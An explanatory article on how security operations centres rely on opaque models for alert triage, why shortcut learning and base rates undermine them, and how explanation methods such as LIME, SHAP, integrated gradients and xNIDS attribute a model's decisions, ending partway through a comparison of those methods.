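# Black-box models in security decisions, and why chains of models are harder to explain

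## What is a black-box model, and which security decisions rest on one?

A model is a black box to a person who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. It may be a neural network with millions of internal weights, or a short formula that a supplier refuses to publish. The same model can therefore be a black box to the analyst who acts on its score but not to the engineer who built it.

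A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, must decide thousands of times a day whether an event on the network deserves attention. Black-box models now do much of this sorting, and the team increasingly bases its decisions on a score, a label or a paragraph of text from a model.

### The path of a security decision

The process starts with logs, the time-stamped lines in which computers, firewalls and applications record events such as a login, an opened file or a connection to an outside address. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects the logs in one place, where analysts can search them. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide for practitioners, the SIEM then compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity, applies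 rules and filters, and raises an alert when something looks unusual.

Somebody then has to triage the alert, either dismissing it or escalating it for investigation. Junior ("tier-1") analysts usually do this, and more senior colleagues handle the alerts they escalate. In many cases, the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate, as when an administrator runs a maintenance script at night. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls these alerts benign triggers. Escalating one needlessly wastes an analyst's time, but a dismissed alert may never get a second look, and any attack behind it continues.

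The response comes last. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs "playbooks", which are lists of steps the team wrote in advance, such as quarantining a computer, blocking traffic or revoking credentials.

Security teams are under pressure to automate alert screening because they receive many alerts and few are linked to real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 works, cites a measurement from one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At 100,000 alerts a day, that would be about ten. A classifier that caught all ten and misjudged only 1% of the rest would still give analysts about a thousand false alarms.

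Teams therefore put a filter in front of the queue. In the survey's formulation, the filter is a function that takes an alert's features and returns "pass" or "suppress". Its designers try to minimize the miss rate, P(suppress | malicious), while keeping P(suppress) above a target, because a filter that suppresses nothing is useless. Production systems typically tolerate a miss rate below 2%. At 2%, a team that receives ten malicious alerts a day would miss one every five days on average.

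### The models along the path

In detection, anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. DeepLog, a 2017 system that later work still uses as a baseline, treats a log like a language. Its neural network predicts the next entry from the ones before, and an entry that fits the prediction badly counts as an anomaly. Malware classifiers learn from examples of harmful and harmless files. Tools for user and entity behaviour analytics score how far an account or machine has departed from its usual behaviour.

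Other models work on the alerts themselves. DeepCASE (2022) summarises the events that preceded an alert and groups similar sequences, so that an analyst labels each group once instead of labelling every event in it. In its evaluation, this cut workload by more than 90%. Risk scores then rank the remaining alerts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, a common production design combines the alert's severity, the machine's importance, matches against lists of known threats, and the user's behavioural anomaly score. The anomaly score is itself the output of a model, so the single number an analyst sees may depend on a second black box.

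The newest of these systems are agents, language models that choose and carry out steps such as searching logs. A triage agent starts from one alert, queries the SIEM, reads the results, may query again, and then closes or escalates the alert with a written rationale. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising such an agent on 1,247 alerts from a replayed four-day attack. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. Their own design, in which several agents check one another, missed 3.1% but sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. These figures come from a single scenario in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts belonged to two kinds of noisy web scanning, so they are weak evidence of how well the designs detect quiet intrusions. Some of the more favourable results come from much smaller tests. For example, *A Survey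 of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on six synthetic alerts.

Ndichu and colleagues judge that the evidence does not yet support full autonomy for critical decisions. They cite a field study in which 45 analysts put 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, mostly to make sense of commands and to write or edit text rather than to have the model make serious decisions. But their survey also describes SOAR products that automatically close an alert, escalate it, or contain the threat, depending on a model's confidence. Automatic closing is probably the easiest of these actions to overlook, because nobody receives anything to review.

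Anyone on the team can read the steps of the playbook at the end, but the verdict that triggers it is opaque. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an incident, isolate it and disrupt the service. It considers these platforms unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

### Why a model is opaque

The sociologist Jenna Burrell examined spam filters, card-fraud detection and credit scoring in *How the machine thinks* (2016), and distinguished three forms of opacity that people tend to treat as one. Each has a counterpart in a SOC.

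Some models are black boxes because their makers keep them secret. Some commercial platforms use analysts' verdicts to update their detectors, but their makers do not disclose how the verdicts change the detectors. A SOC that buys such a product may notice that it no longer receives a certain kind of alert and have no way to find out why. Makers withhold this logic partly to protect trade secrets and partly because an attacker who can predict how a detector behaves can design an attack that it classifies as harmless.

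Another is lack of skill in the reader. Suppose the model that scores logins is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the login and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is a feature, such as "country not seen before for this account" (1 if true, 0 if not), each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant. A weight of 1.2 on the new-country feature multiplies the estimated odds of a malicious login by e^1.2, or about 3.3. A statistician can work this out from the formula, but an analyst who knows attackers' habits well and has never learned about log-odds understands no more from seeing the formula than if it were secret.

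Burrell's remaining form of opacity arises from machine learning itself. A deep neural network that processes a stream of log entries learns complex, non-linear relationships between inputs and outputs, which even security researchers find hard to interpret (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023, *SoK*). Printing every weight would not help, because hardly any single weight corresponds to something an analyst could name. Language models are opaque in the same way. Tsegai and colleagues also ran their design on Qwen3.5 9B, whose weights are public, but public weights alone do not show how the model came to close an alert.

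Disclosure addresses secrecy and training addresses lack of skill, but complexity remains after both, and explanation methods are mainly meant to address it. A neural detector bought from a supplier can be opaque in all these ways at once, so the supplier can easily blame complexity when the actual obstacle is a contract.

### Explanation, evidence and record

Suppose a model flags a 3 a.m. login to a payroll clerk's account from a country where the clerk has never worked, and a playbook locks the account. An explanation shows the analyst which features of the login affected the score, for example that the country mattered more than the hour. Evidence that the decision was right has to come from another source, such as the clerk, who answers the phone at home and knows nothing about the login. The record lists the input, the score, the model version that produced it, the action taken and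 when it was taken.

People who ask "why did the system do that?" may want any of these, and having one does not supply the others. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The system may be right that an intruder has the clerk's password, but give an explanation that names the wrong features. It may also explain exactly why it flagged a login that turns out to be innocent, because the clerk is on holiday and could not sleep.

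NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a 2023 framework for managing AI risks that the institute is now revising, makes a related distinction. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the output means to the user. The framework covers whether the decision was correct separately, under validity and reliability.

The triage agents show that a decision can have a complete record and an accurate rationale but no evidence to support it. In some runs the agent's searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, and in those runs four of the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues studied dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The record of such a run can be complete, with both the query and its empty result on file, and the written rationale can accurately state that the agent based its decision on the empty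 result. The dismissal still lacks evidence, because an empty result shows only that this particular search found nothing.

### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly, such as a small decision tree or the logistic regression above. Phillips and colleagues call these models self-interpretable because the model is its own explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision, often one that can only feed the model inputs and read its outputs.

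An explanation can also be local, covering one decision or a small set of them, or global, covering the model's behaviour across all its inputs. In the logistic regression, the weights w are the global explanation, and the products w·x for last night's login are the local one. An analyst investigating an alert usually needs a local explanation, while whoever is deciding whether to buy or keep the model needs a global one.

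Researchers disagree over whether security teams need black-box models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose position the NIST report summarises, argues against using them for high-stakes decisions unless no interpretable model is as accurate, and says that often one is. Bhusal and colleagues, writing about security, counter that deep networks often outperform simpler models on raw data such as system logs. Both may be right, about different stages of security work. Ndichu and colleagues found that on structured alerts, where each alert is a row of attributes such as severity, source and hour, deep networks have only a limited advantage over ensembles of decision trees, unless the task involves sequences or graphs. That would make a black box easier to justify in detection than in triage, though an ensemble of several hundred trees is also too complex for anyone to follow by hand.

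The most important distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Bhusal and colleagues give the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many of a machine's network entry points in search of an open one. An explanation that cites many short connections and few successful logins agrees with what any analyst knows about such scans. They treat that agreement as a reason to trust the model's decision, but it only makes the explanation plausible. Suppose that every scan in the training data came from the same laboratory computer, and the model learned to recognize that computer's address. A faithful explanation would then cite the address. The analyst would think this a poor explanation, even though the address would be the most useful thing she could learn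 about the model. The NIST report also separates the two qualities, calling them "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful", and notes that they can conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but of little use to its audience, and shortening it for clarity may leave it incomplete.

### A typical chain

A verdict often comes from several models in a row. A chain is a system in which one model's output is an input to another. Each model or agent in the chain is a stage, and a hand-over is what one stage passes on, whether a score, a label, a text or a search result.

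In a typical security chain, an identity-risk model might compare the country, device and hour of each login with the account's habits and return a risk score. On the employee's laptop, a host-behaviour model tracks which programs start which others and returns an anomaly score. A triage model takes both scores, perhaps with a note of how important the laptop is, and returns a verdict of "close", "escalate" or "contain". If the verdict is "contain", a playbook revokes the employee's credentials and cuts the laptop off from the network. The triage model receives the two scores but not the login or program data behind them.

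Chains of agents instead pass text and search results to one another. *CORTEX* (2025) divides alert triage among agents with specialised roles, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) coordinates several language models in a workflow that its developers describe as not fully autonomous. In the design by Tsegai and colleagues, a Strategist decides what evidence to look for and proposes a decision, an Executor runs the searches, an Adversary challenges the proposal, and a Judge either rules on the alert or sends the others back to investigate further. All four share a ledger and can add entries but not delete them.

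## What goes wrong when nobody can say why a model decided?

An opaque model does little harm as long as its decisions stay correct, but the usual test can't guarantee that they will. Developers usually hold back part of their data, let the trained model classify it and count the errors. A model can make almost no errors on this data without having learned anything about attacks.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

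The port-scan detector that had learned to recognise one laboratory computer would score very well in such a test, because the held-back scans came from the same computer. Its score would not distinguish it from a detector that recognises port scans.

To expose such shortcuts, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee, a tool that imitates a black box with a decision tree small enough for an expert to read. It needs only a set of inputs and the black box's answers to them, and it works as follows:

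1. Trustee runs the inputs through the black box and records the answers. The tree will learn to reproduce these answers, whether or not they are correct.
2. It draws a random sample of the data (the researchers suggest 30%), trains a tree on one part of the sample and tries it on the other.
3. Wherever the tree and the black box disagree, it adds the case to the data again with the black box's answer, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
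4. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one that agrees most closely with the black box.
5. It cuts this tree back to the few branches that classify the most inputs, ten by default.
6. It repeats the whole procedure about ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others, which makes it less likely that the result is an accident of sampling.

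An expert then reads the tree. If two or three features are enough to reproduce thousands of decisions, either the problem is easy or the model has learned a shortcut.

One model Jacobs and colleagues examined was a neural network that distinguished traffic in a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds) were both at least 99.9%. Its input was the first 784 bytes of each session, but Trustee reproduced all its test decisions with a decision tree that used only three of those bytes. Three were enough because the recordings differed in format. All the non-VPN recordings began with an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information, while about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one. The same byte position therefore held a protocol number in one group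 and part of a hardware address in the other, so the network could separate the groups without using anything specific to VPNs.

The researchers then changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN traffic. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.955, although the network would have misclassified every VPN sample if the tree had described everything it did. The score fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input. The network had many shortcuts and could do without any one of them. So even a tree that matches a model on every test case may describe only one of the ways the model reaches its answers.

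Other detectors failed as soon as the attack changed slightly. One was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained on a public collection of simulated attacks to recognise Heartbleed, which makes a vulnerable server send back pieces of its memory. It caught every Heartbleed case in the test, but there were only about three. In the recorded attacks, the attacker never closed the connection, which gave the traffic an unusual profile. When Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed the connection each time, the forest caught none.

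Another detector, nPrintML, scored 0.999 on the same collection. It relied on a counter in each packet that drops by one at every router. In the simulation, this counter reflected where the attacking machines were and which operating system they ran. On traffic from a university campus, the detector recognised none of 1,344 attempts to overload a service.

Jacobs and colleagues chose their cases because the code and data were public, and they warn that a handful of such cases does not represent the field. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give a broader picture. They reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common flaws:

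| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data differ from what the model will meet in use |
| Label inaccuracy | Some "malicious" and "benign" labels are wrong, or become wrong later |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it would not have in practice, such as later attacks |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns accidental differences between the classes |
| Biased parameter selection | Developers tune the settings on the test data |
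| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with a simpler method |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen figure hides the errors that matter |
| Base-rate fallacy | People interpret the results without allowing for how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Developers never test the model under realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | Developers ignore attackers who target the model itself |

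Every paper had at least three of these flaws. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Spurious correlations were hard to count because reviewers could not rule them out when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions.

Arp and colleagues also measured how much the flaws matter. They trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with malware from Google Play. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, which understated how much more malware the detector missed. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

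They then compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of several neural networks, with a rule that flags any ten-second window with an unusual number of packets. They tested both on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Jacobs and colleagues later extracted a decision tree from Kitsune and found that it, too, mainly measured traffic volume on this recording. When they spread the attack out over time, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the normal range. The recording was too easy to show that Kitsune is a good detector, though neither result means that it fails on other attacks.

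Realistic tests are still scarce. Ndichu and colleagues sorted the 87 core studies in their 2026 survey by quality of evidence, and only a small subset had tested a system in production or in the field.

### A weakness that outsiders found

A shortcut becomes more dangerous once an attacker knows about it. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber disclosed that they could get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as harmful or harmless. The model relied too heavily on certain details of a file, according to the CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The researchers worked out which details and made simple changes to known malware, without rewriting it, so that the product classified it as harmless. They reported success with about 85% of the files they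 tried. Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests, and CERT said that an attacker would need little effort either way.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed that this was a "universal bypass". It said that the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and that customers had other protections, such as controls on scripts and memory. The company added checks for tampered features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and advised makers of security products to keep rules and other traditional defences alongside machine learning.

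Customers saw only the product's verdicts, so they could not notice how much those verdicts depended on a few details. Outsiders found out anyway, and the CERT Coordination Center considered their method likely to work on other products that use machine learning. Arp and colleagues recommend that developers test against an attacker who knows the system, adapts to it and, where possible, has full access to the model. Explanations could help a defender find such weaknesses earlier, but Bhusal and colleagues warn that an adversary can exploit explanations too, for instance to reconstruct large parts of a data set.

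### Alerts that nobody can sort

Even a detector with no shortcuts, which nobody is trying to fool, produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it examines 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- share of alerts that are real: 10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

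The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Catching more attacks would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. Even if the detector caught all ten, that share would still be about 9%. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share to about half.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small installation with two intrusions a day. If the system caught both but also raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the person in charge to stop caring about the alarms long before there were that many false ones.

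Security staff can be overloaded with alerts even when no opaque model is involved. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing centre, where a monitoring tool raised alerts using human-written rules. The SOC's nine staff still faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, and at least 27% were failed attack attempts.

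With a black-box model, an analyst loses a quick way to sort alerts. If a rule flags a computer for running an outdated version of Java, the analyst can see what the rule matched, remember that an old application needs that version, and close the alert within seconds. If a model gives the same computer an anomaly score of 0.93, she has nothing to compare with what she knows and must investigate from the beginning. At 15 minutes each, the 110 alerts in the example would take more than 27 hours of work a day.

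Judging alerts depends heavily on knowing the particular organisation. In interviews with 21 practitioners, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that most supposed false positives were benign triggers, which make sense only to someone who knows what is normal there. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a simulation by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did. Many organisations now hire an outside company to run their SOC. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) point out in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that analysts at these companies switch between customers and have limited insight into how each business works.

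According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming the queue by severity, or relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign, and each habit leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. An analyst who follows a score because she cannot check it no longer provides a second opinion. Yang and colleagues cite the breach at the retailer Target, where the security team received alerts but did not act on them.

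Knowing a model's reason does not always help an analyst. *The Beautiful Lies of Machine Learning in Security*, a Dark Reading opinion piece by a security vendor's employee, argues that a model's features suit prediction but often mean little to the person handling the alert. An analyst can use "first login from this country" but probably not "byte 49 is below 18", even if the model relied on the second.

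### Decisions that nobody can correct or contest

Suppose the login model locks the payroll clerk's account every time she travels. An engineer who knows that the model gives too much weight to the country can retrain it with more examples of business trips. Without knowing the cause, he can exempt her account from the model, but it would then not flag an intruder who steals her password. He can also raise the alert threshold for everyone, but the model will then miss other attacks.

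Arp and colleagues show what a team can do once it knows the cause. They used entries to a programming contest to study two programs that identify the author of source code by its style. Most contestants had copied a personal template into every entry, including parts they never used. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. They then removed it from the training files as well and retrained the programs, which brought accuracy back to within 6% or 7% of the original.

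The clerk has even fewer options than the engineer. If the SOC says it locked her account because of the country she logged in from, she can show her plane ticket. But she can't dispute a risk score of 0.91 without knowing what produced it, and the analyst who hears her complaint has no better way to judge the score.

The SOC may also have to justify a decision long after making it. At the supercomputing centre, investigating a successful attack took 53 days on average, and about two thirds of the investigations needed more than one analyst. An analyst who joins in the sixth week and finds that a model closed the first alert cannot tell from the score alone whether the model missed something or never received the relevant data. Jacobs and colleagues describe network operators as reluctant to deploy models whose decisions they cannot understand, even when the alternative is a simpler, typically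 less effective set of rules.

### When good test results are enough

If the opaque model catches more attacks than the readable rules, a team that refuses it out of that reluctance will miss attacks it could have stopped. By this argument, a SOC should judge a detector by how well it performs, which it can measure, and leave aside why it works. BlackBerry defended its product on similar grounds after the Cylance disclosure, calling machine learning the most effective tool against malware.

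Explanations can also be wrong, and a team that trusts a wrong explanation may be worse off than one that knows it has none. Bhusal and colleagues found that most of the explanation methods they examined were inconsistent and had low fidelity. Trustee's tree for the VPN model matched every test decision but was still incomplete.

The trees made Jacobs and colleagues suspicious, but they established the failures through further testing, with the new Heartbleed attacks and the campus traffic. A good enough test would have revealed the same failures without any tree, but such a test is hard to think of because traffic can vary in so many ways. The tree for the Heartbleed detector led the researchers to the feature that gave the attacks away, which helped them choose what to vary. Similarly, the record of the triage agents' empty searches shows a developer what to change, which a count of missed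 attacks does not.

A company can rely on testing alone, without knowing how a model works, when the test closely resembles the work, people soon notice mistakes, and nobody gains much by causing them. A model that assigns support tickets to teams meets these conditions. Its developers can train it on last year's tickets and test it on this month's. If it sends a ticket to the wrong team, that team sends it back, so the company can count nearly all the errors.

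Attack detection is harder to test because the attacker chooses what comes next. A detection rate of 99% is an average over past attacks. An attacker who finds a method among the missed 1% can use it repeatedly, and the detector may be useless against that attacker. The data also change as an organisation installs new software and attackers change their methods, so a good result from last year may no longer apply. Developers can retrain the model, as BlackBerry says they must from time to time, but then they have to test the new model.

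Successful attacks are also too rare to estimate a detector's miss rate precisely. The supercomputing centre recorded only 11 in the four years its alert data cover. A detector that misses 24% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 11 (0.76^11 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect record would not rule out a serious weakness. The SOC can measure false alarms much more precisely because it has plenty of harmless events, but it will rarely learn of an attack the model dismissed unless someone checks a sample of the dismissed alerts.

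## How can one model's decision be explained, and how good are the explanations?

Most methods for explaining a single decision use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the model's output. Suppose a model scores activity on the payroll clerk's account from 0 to 1 and looks for only two signs, a login from a new country and a large transfer:

| New country | Large transfer | Risk score |
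|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.3 |
| no | yes | 0.2 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

An alert with both signs scores 0.9, and an analyst wants to know how much each sign contributed. The four rows describe the model completely, but explanation methods still give different answers.

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one sign at a time. Without the new country the score falls to 0.2, and without the transfer it falls to 0.3, so occlusion credits the country with 0.7 and the transfer with 0.6. These add up to 1.3, although the two signs together raised the score by only 0.8. The total is too high because the signs have a much larger effect together than separately, and occlusion counts that extra effect twice, once for each sign.

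### Methods that need only the model's answers

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, tested it against five other methods. It works as follows:

1. LIME makes many copies of the case (500 in their tests) and switches off randomly chosen features in each copy.
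2. It runs the copies through the black box and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight π, which is larger for copies that resemble the original case.
4. It fits a linear formula g to the black box f by minimizing the sum of π(x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))² over all copies x′.
5. It returns the coefficients of g as the attributions.

In the example, only four different copies are possible. If LIME ignores the copy with neither sign because it is too far from the alert, it finds

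g = −0.4 + 0.7 × country + 0.6 × transfer

and the attributions are the same as for occlusion. The formula fits the alert and its two neighbours exactly, but it gives activity with neither sign an impossible score of −0.4. If LIME weights all four copies equally, the attributions drop to 0.45 and 0.35, and the formula gives the alert itself a score of 0.775 instead of 0.9. An analyst who sees only the attributions can't tell which weighting produced them.

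SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The features are the players and the model's score is the payout. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is the amount by which adding i raises the score. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, the formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of i.

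With two features there are only two orders:

- country: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.45
- transfer: ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.35

The values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but they don't show that most of this rise comes from the two signs occurring together. The country alone adds 0.2, and the transfer alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. An analyst who reads "country: 0.45" might expect a new country alone to bring the score to 0.55, when it actually brings it to 0.3. A model that always added 0.45 for the country and 0.35 for the transfer, whether or not the other was present, would produce the same explanation for this alert but would raise the alarm about many more business trips.

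The values also depend on the baseline, the reference input that the method compares the case with. The baseline in the calculation above is activity with neither sign. For a sales team that is always abroad, a login from a new country with no large transfer might be a more sensible baseline. The score would then rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and the transfer would get all the credit.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination of features. A model of PDF files that Warnecke and colleagues tested has 135 features, and so more than 10⁴⁰ combinations. SHAP therefore usually estimates the values. One common version follows the same steps as LIME but chooses the weights in step 3 so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

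A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, rather than assigning shares of credit. If the playbook locks accounts at 0.5, the clerk's alert has two counterfactuals. With a login from a familiar country, the score would have been 0.2, and without the large transfer, it would have been 0.3. Either is easier to dispute than an attribution, and together they show that the lock required both signs. With hundreds of features, there may be very many counterfactuals, and someone has to decide what counts as a small change and which changes are realistic.

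DeepAID, a counterfactual method for security, searches for the normal case closest to an anomaly. Bhusal and colleagues applied it to the log detector DeepLog, which had flagged a sequence of events in a distributed file system. DeepAID identified one event, an exception, and found that DeepLog would have classified the sequence as normal if the log had shown "Verification succeeded" in its place. DeepAID uses the network's internal weights as well as its outputs, although a counterfactual search can work with outputs alone.

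### Methods that need the model's weights

If a team has the neural network itself, it can calculate how sensitive the score y is to a small change in each input. This is the gradient, ∂y/∂xᵢ. To get one for the example, the four scores need a formula that connects them:

y = 0.1 + 0.2c + 0.1t + 0.5ct

c stands for the new country and t for the large transfer. At the alert, where both equal 1, the gradient is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for the country and 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for the transfer. Occlusion gives the same values.

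Gradients can fail when a network is very sure of its answer. If a feature has already pushed the score close to its maximum, a small change in the feature hardly moves the score, and the gradient is near zero even though the feature decided the case. Integrated gradients address this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

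The gradient for the country rises from 0.2 to 0.7 along the line, with an average of 0.45. The average for the transfer is 0.35. These results equal the Shapley values, though the two methods can differ on other models. The calculation uses some inputs that can't exist, such as a login that is half from a new country. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps.

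Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and works backwards to the input features. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and received three quarters of its input from one neuron and a quarter from another, those two neurons get 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from the output to the input features. A related method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, so the attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs on the actual and baseline inputs.

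For an alert, all these methods return a list of features, each with a positive or negative number. If the model reads a log, each event gets a number. Software can show the list as a coloured heat map, but somebody still has to work out what it means when, for example, event 10 scores highest.

### Methods designed for security data

LIME assumes that a linear formula can describe the model near the case being explained, and that the features are independent. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) argues that security data often violate both assumptions. In a program, for example, the meaning of a byte depends on the bytes around it. The paper adds that one wrongly highlighted byte can mislead someone analysing code, whereas a few wrongly highlighted pixels in a photograph do little harm.

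LEMNA also makes altered copies of the case and needs only the model's outputs for them. It then fits a weighted mixture of several linear formulas, which can follow a curved boundary between "malicious" and "harmless" better than a single linear formula can. A penalty on differences between neighbouring coefficients (the "fused lasso") gives adjacent features similar attributions. For a suspicious program, LEMNA therefore tends to highlight a stretch of code instead of scattered bytes. Guo and colleagues tested it on a PDF malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in machine code, and reported much higher fidelity than existing methods.

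Similar scores for neighbours make less sense for network traffic. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *XNIDS*, point out that the fields for TCP and UDP, two ways of sending data, may stand next to each other in the input although a packet uses only one of them. Intrusion detectors also judge a packet partly by earlier packets, which the older methods ignore. Their own method, xNIDS, explains an alert in four steps:

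1. It looks for a short stretch of earlier traffic that gives almost the same score as the full history, within 0.01. It then drops hosts and protocols that make no difference.
2. It generates variations of this traffic and changes recent packets more often than old ones, because they usually have more influence.
3. It groups related fields and fits a linear formula with penalties that remove whole groups as well as single fields.
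4. It turns the remaining fields into a rule for a firewall or a similar tool.

xNIDS can work without the detector's weights, but it needs the recent traffic and works best if it knows how the detector groups its features. For an alert about a machine that was scanning the network, it named three protocols the attacker had used. A method that examined only the last packet could have found one at most. The resulting rule blocked the scanning machine.

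The team chooses how broad the rules should be. In one set of tests, rules that blocked only the malicious connections stopped 74.3% of malicious traffic and 0.3% of harmless traffic. Broader rules, which blocked a whole machine when the explanation pointed to one, stopped 95.7% of malicious traffic and about 1.5% of harmless traffic. Over 90% of explanations took less than 0.6 seconds. This speed helps during an attack, but if rules take effect automatically, nobody checks the explanations behind them first.

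### Testing the explanations

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a neural network's decision, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Warnecke and colleagues applied six explanation methods (LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, gradients, integrated gradients and LRP) to four neural networks with four to six layers each. Two of the networks detected malicious Android apps, one detected malicious PDF files and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code.

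To measure accuracy, they removed the features that an explanation ranked highest, one after another, and watched the network's score for its original verdict. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the score should fall quickly. They also measured sparsity, meaning how many features an explanation leaves near zero, because an analyst can't examine thousands of them. For stability, they repeated each explanation and counted how many of the top features stayed the same. The averages over the four networks were:

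| Method | Needs weights | Score remaining (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (1 is best) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
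| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | under 0.1 |

LEMNA, which its developers designed for security, did worse than LIME on every measure in the table. For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 instructions as clearly relevant, while LEMNA marked 2,048. LEMNA took about an hour on the largest app.

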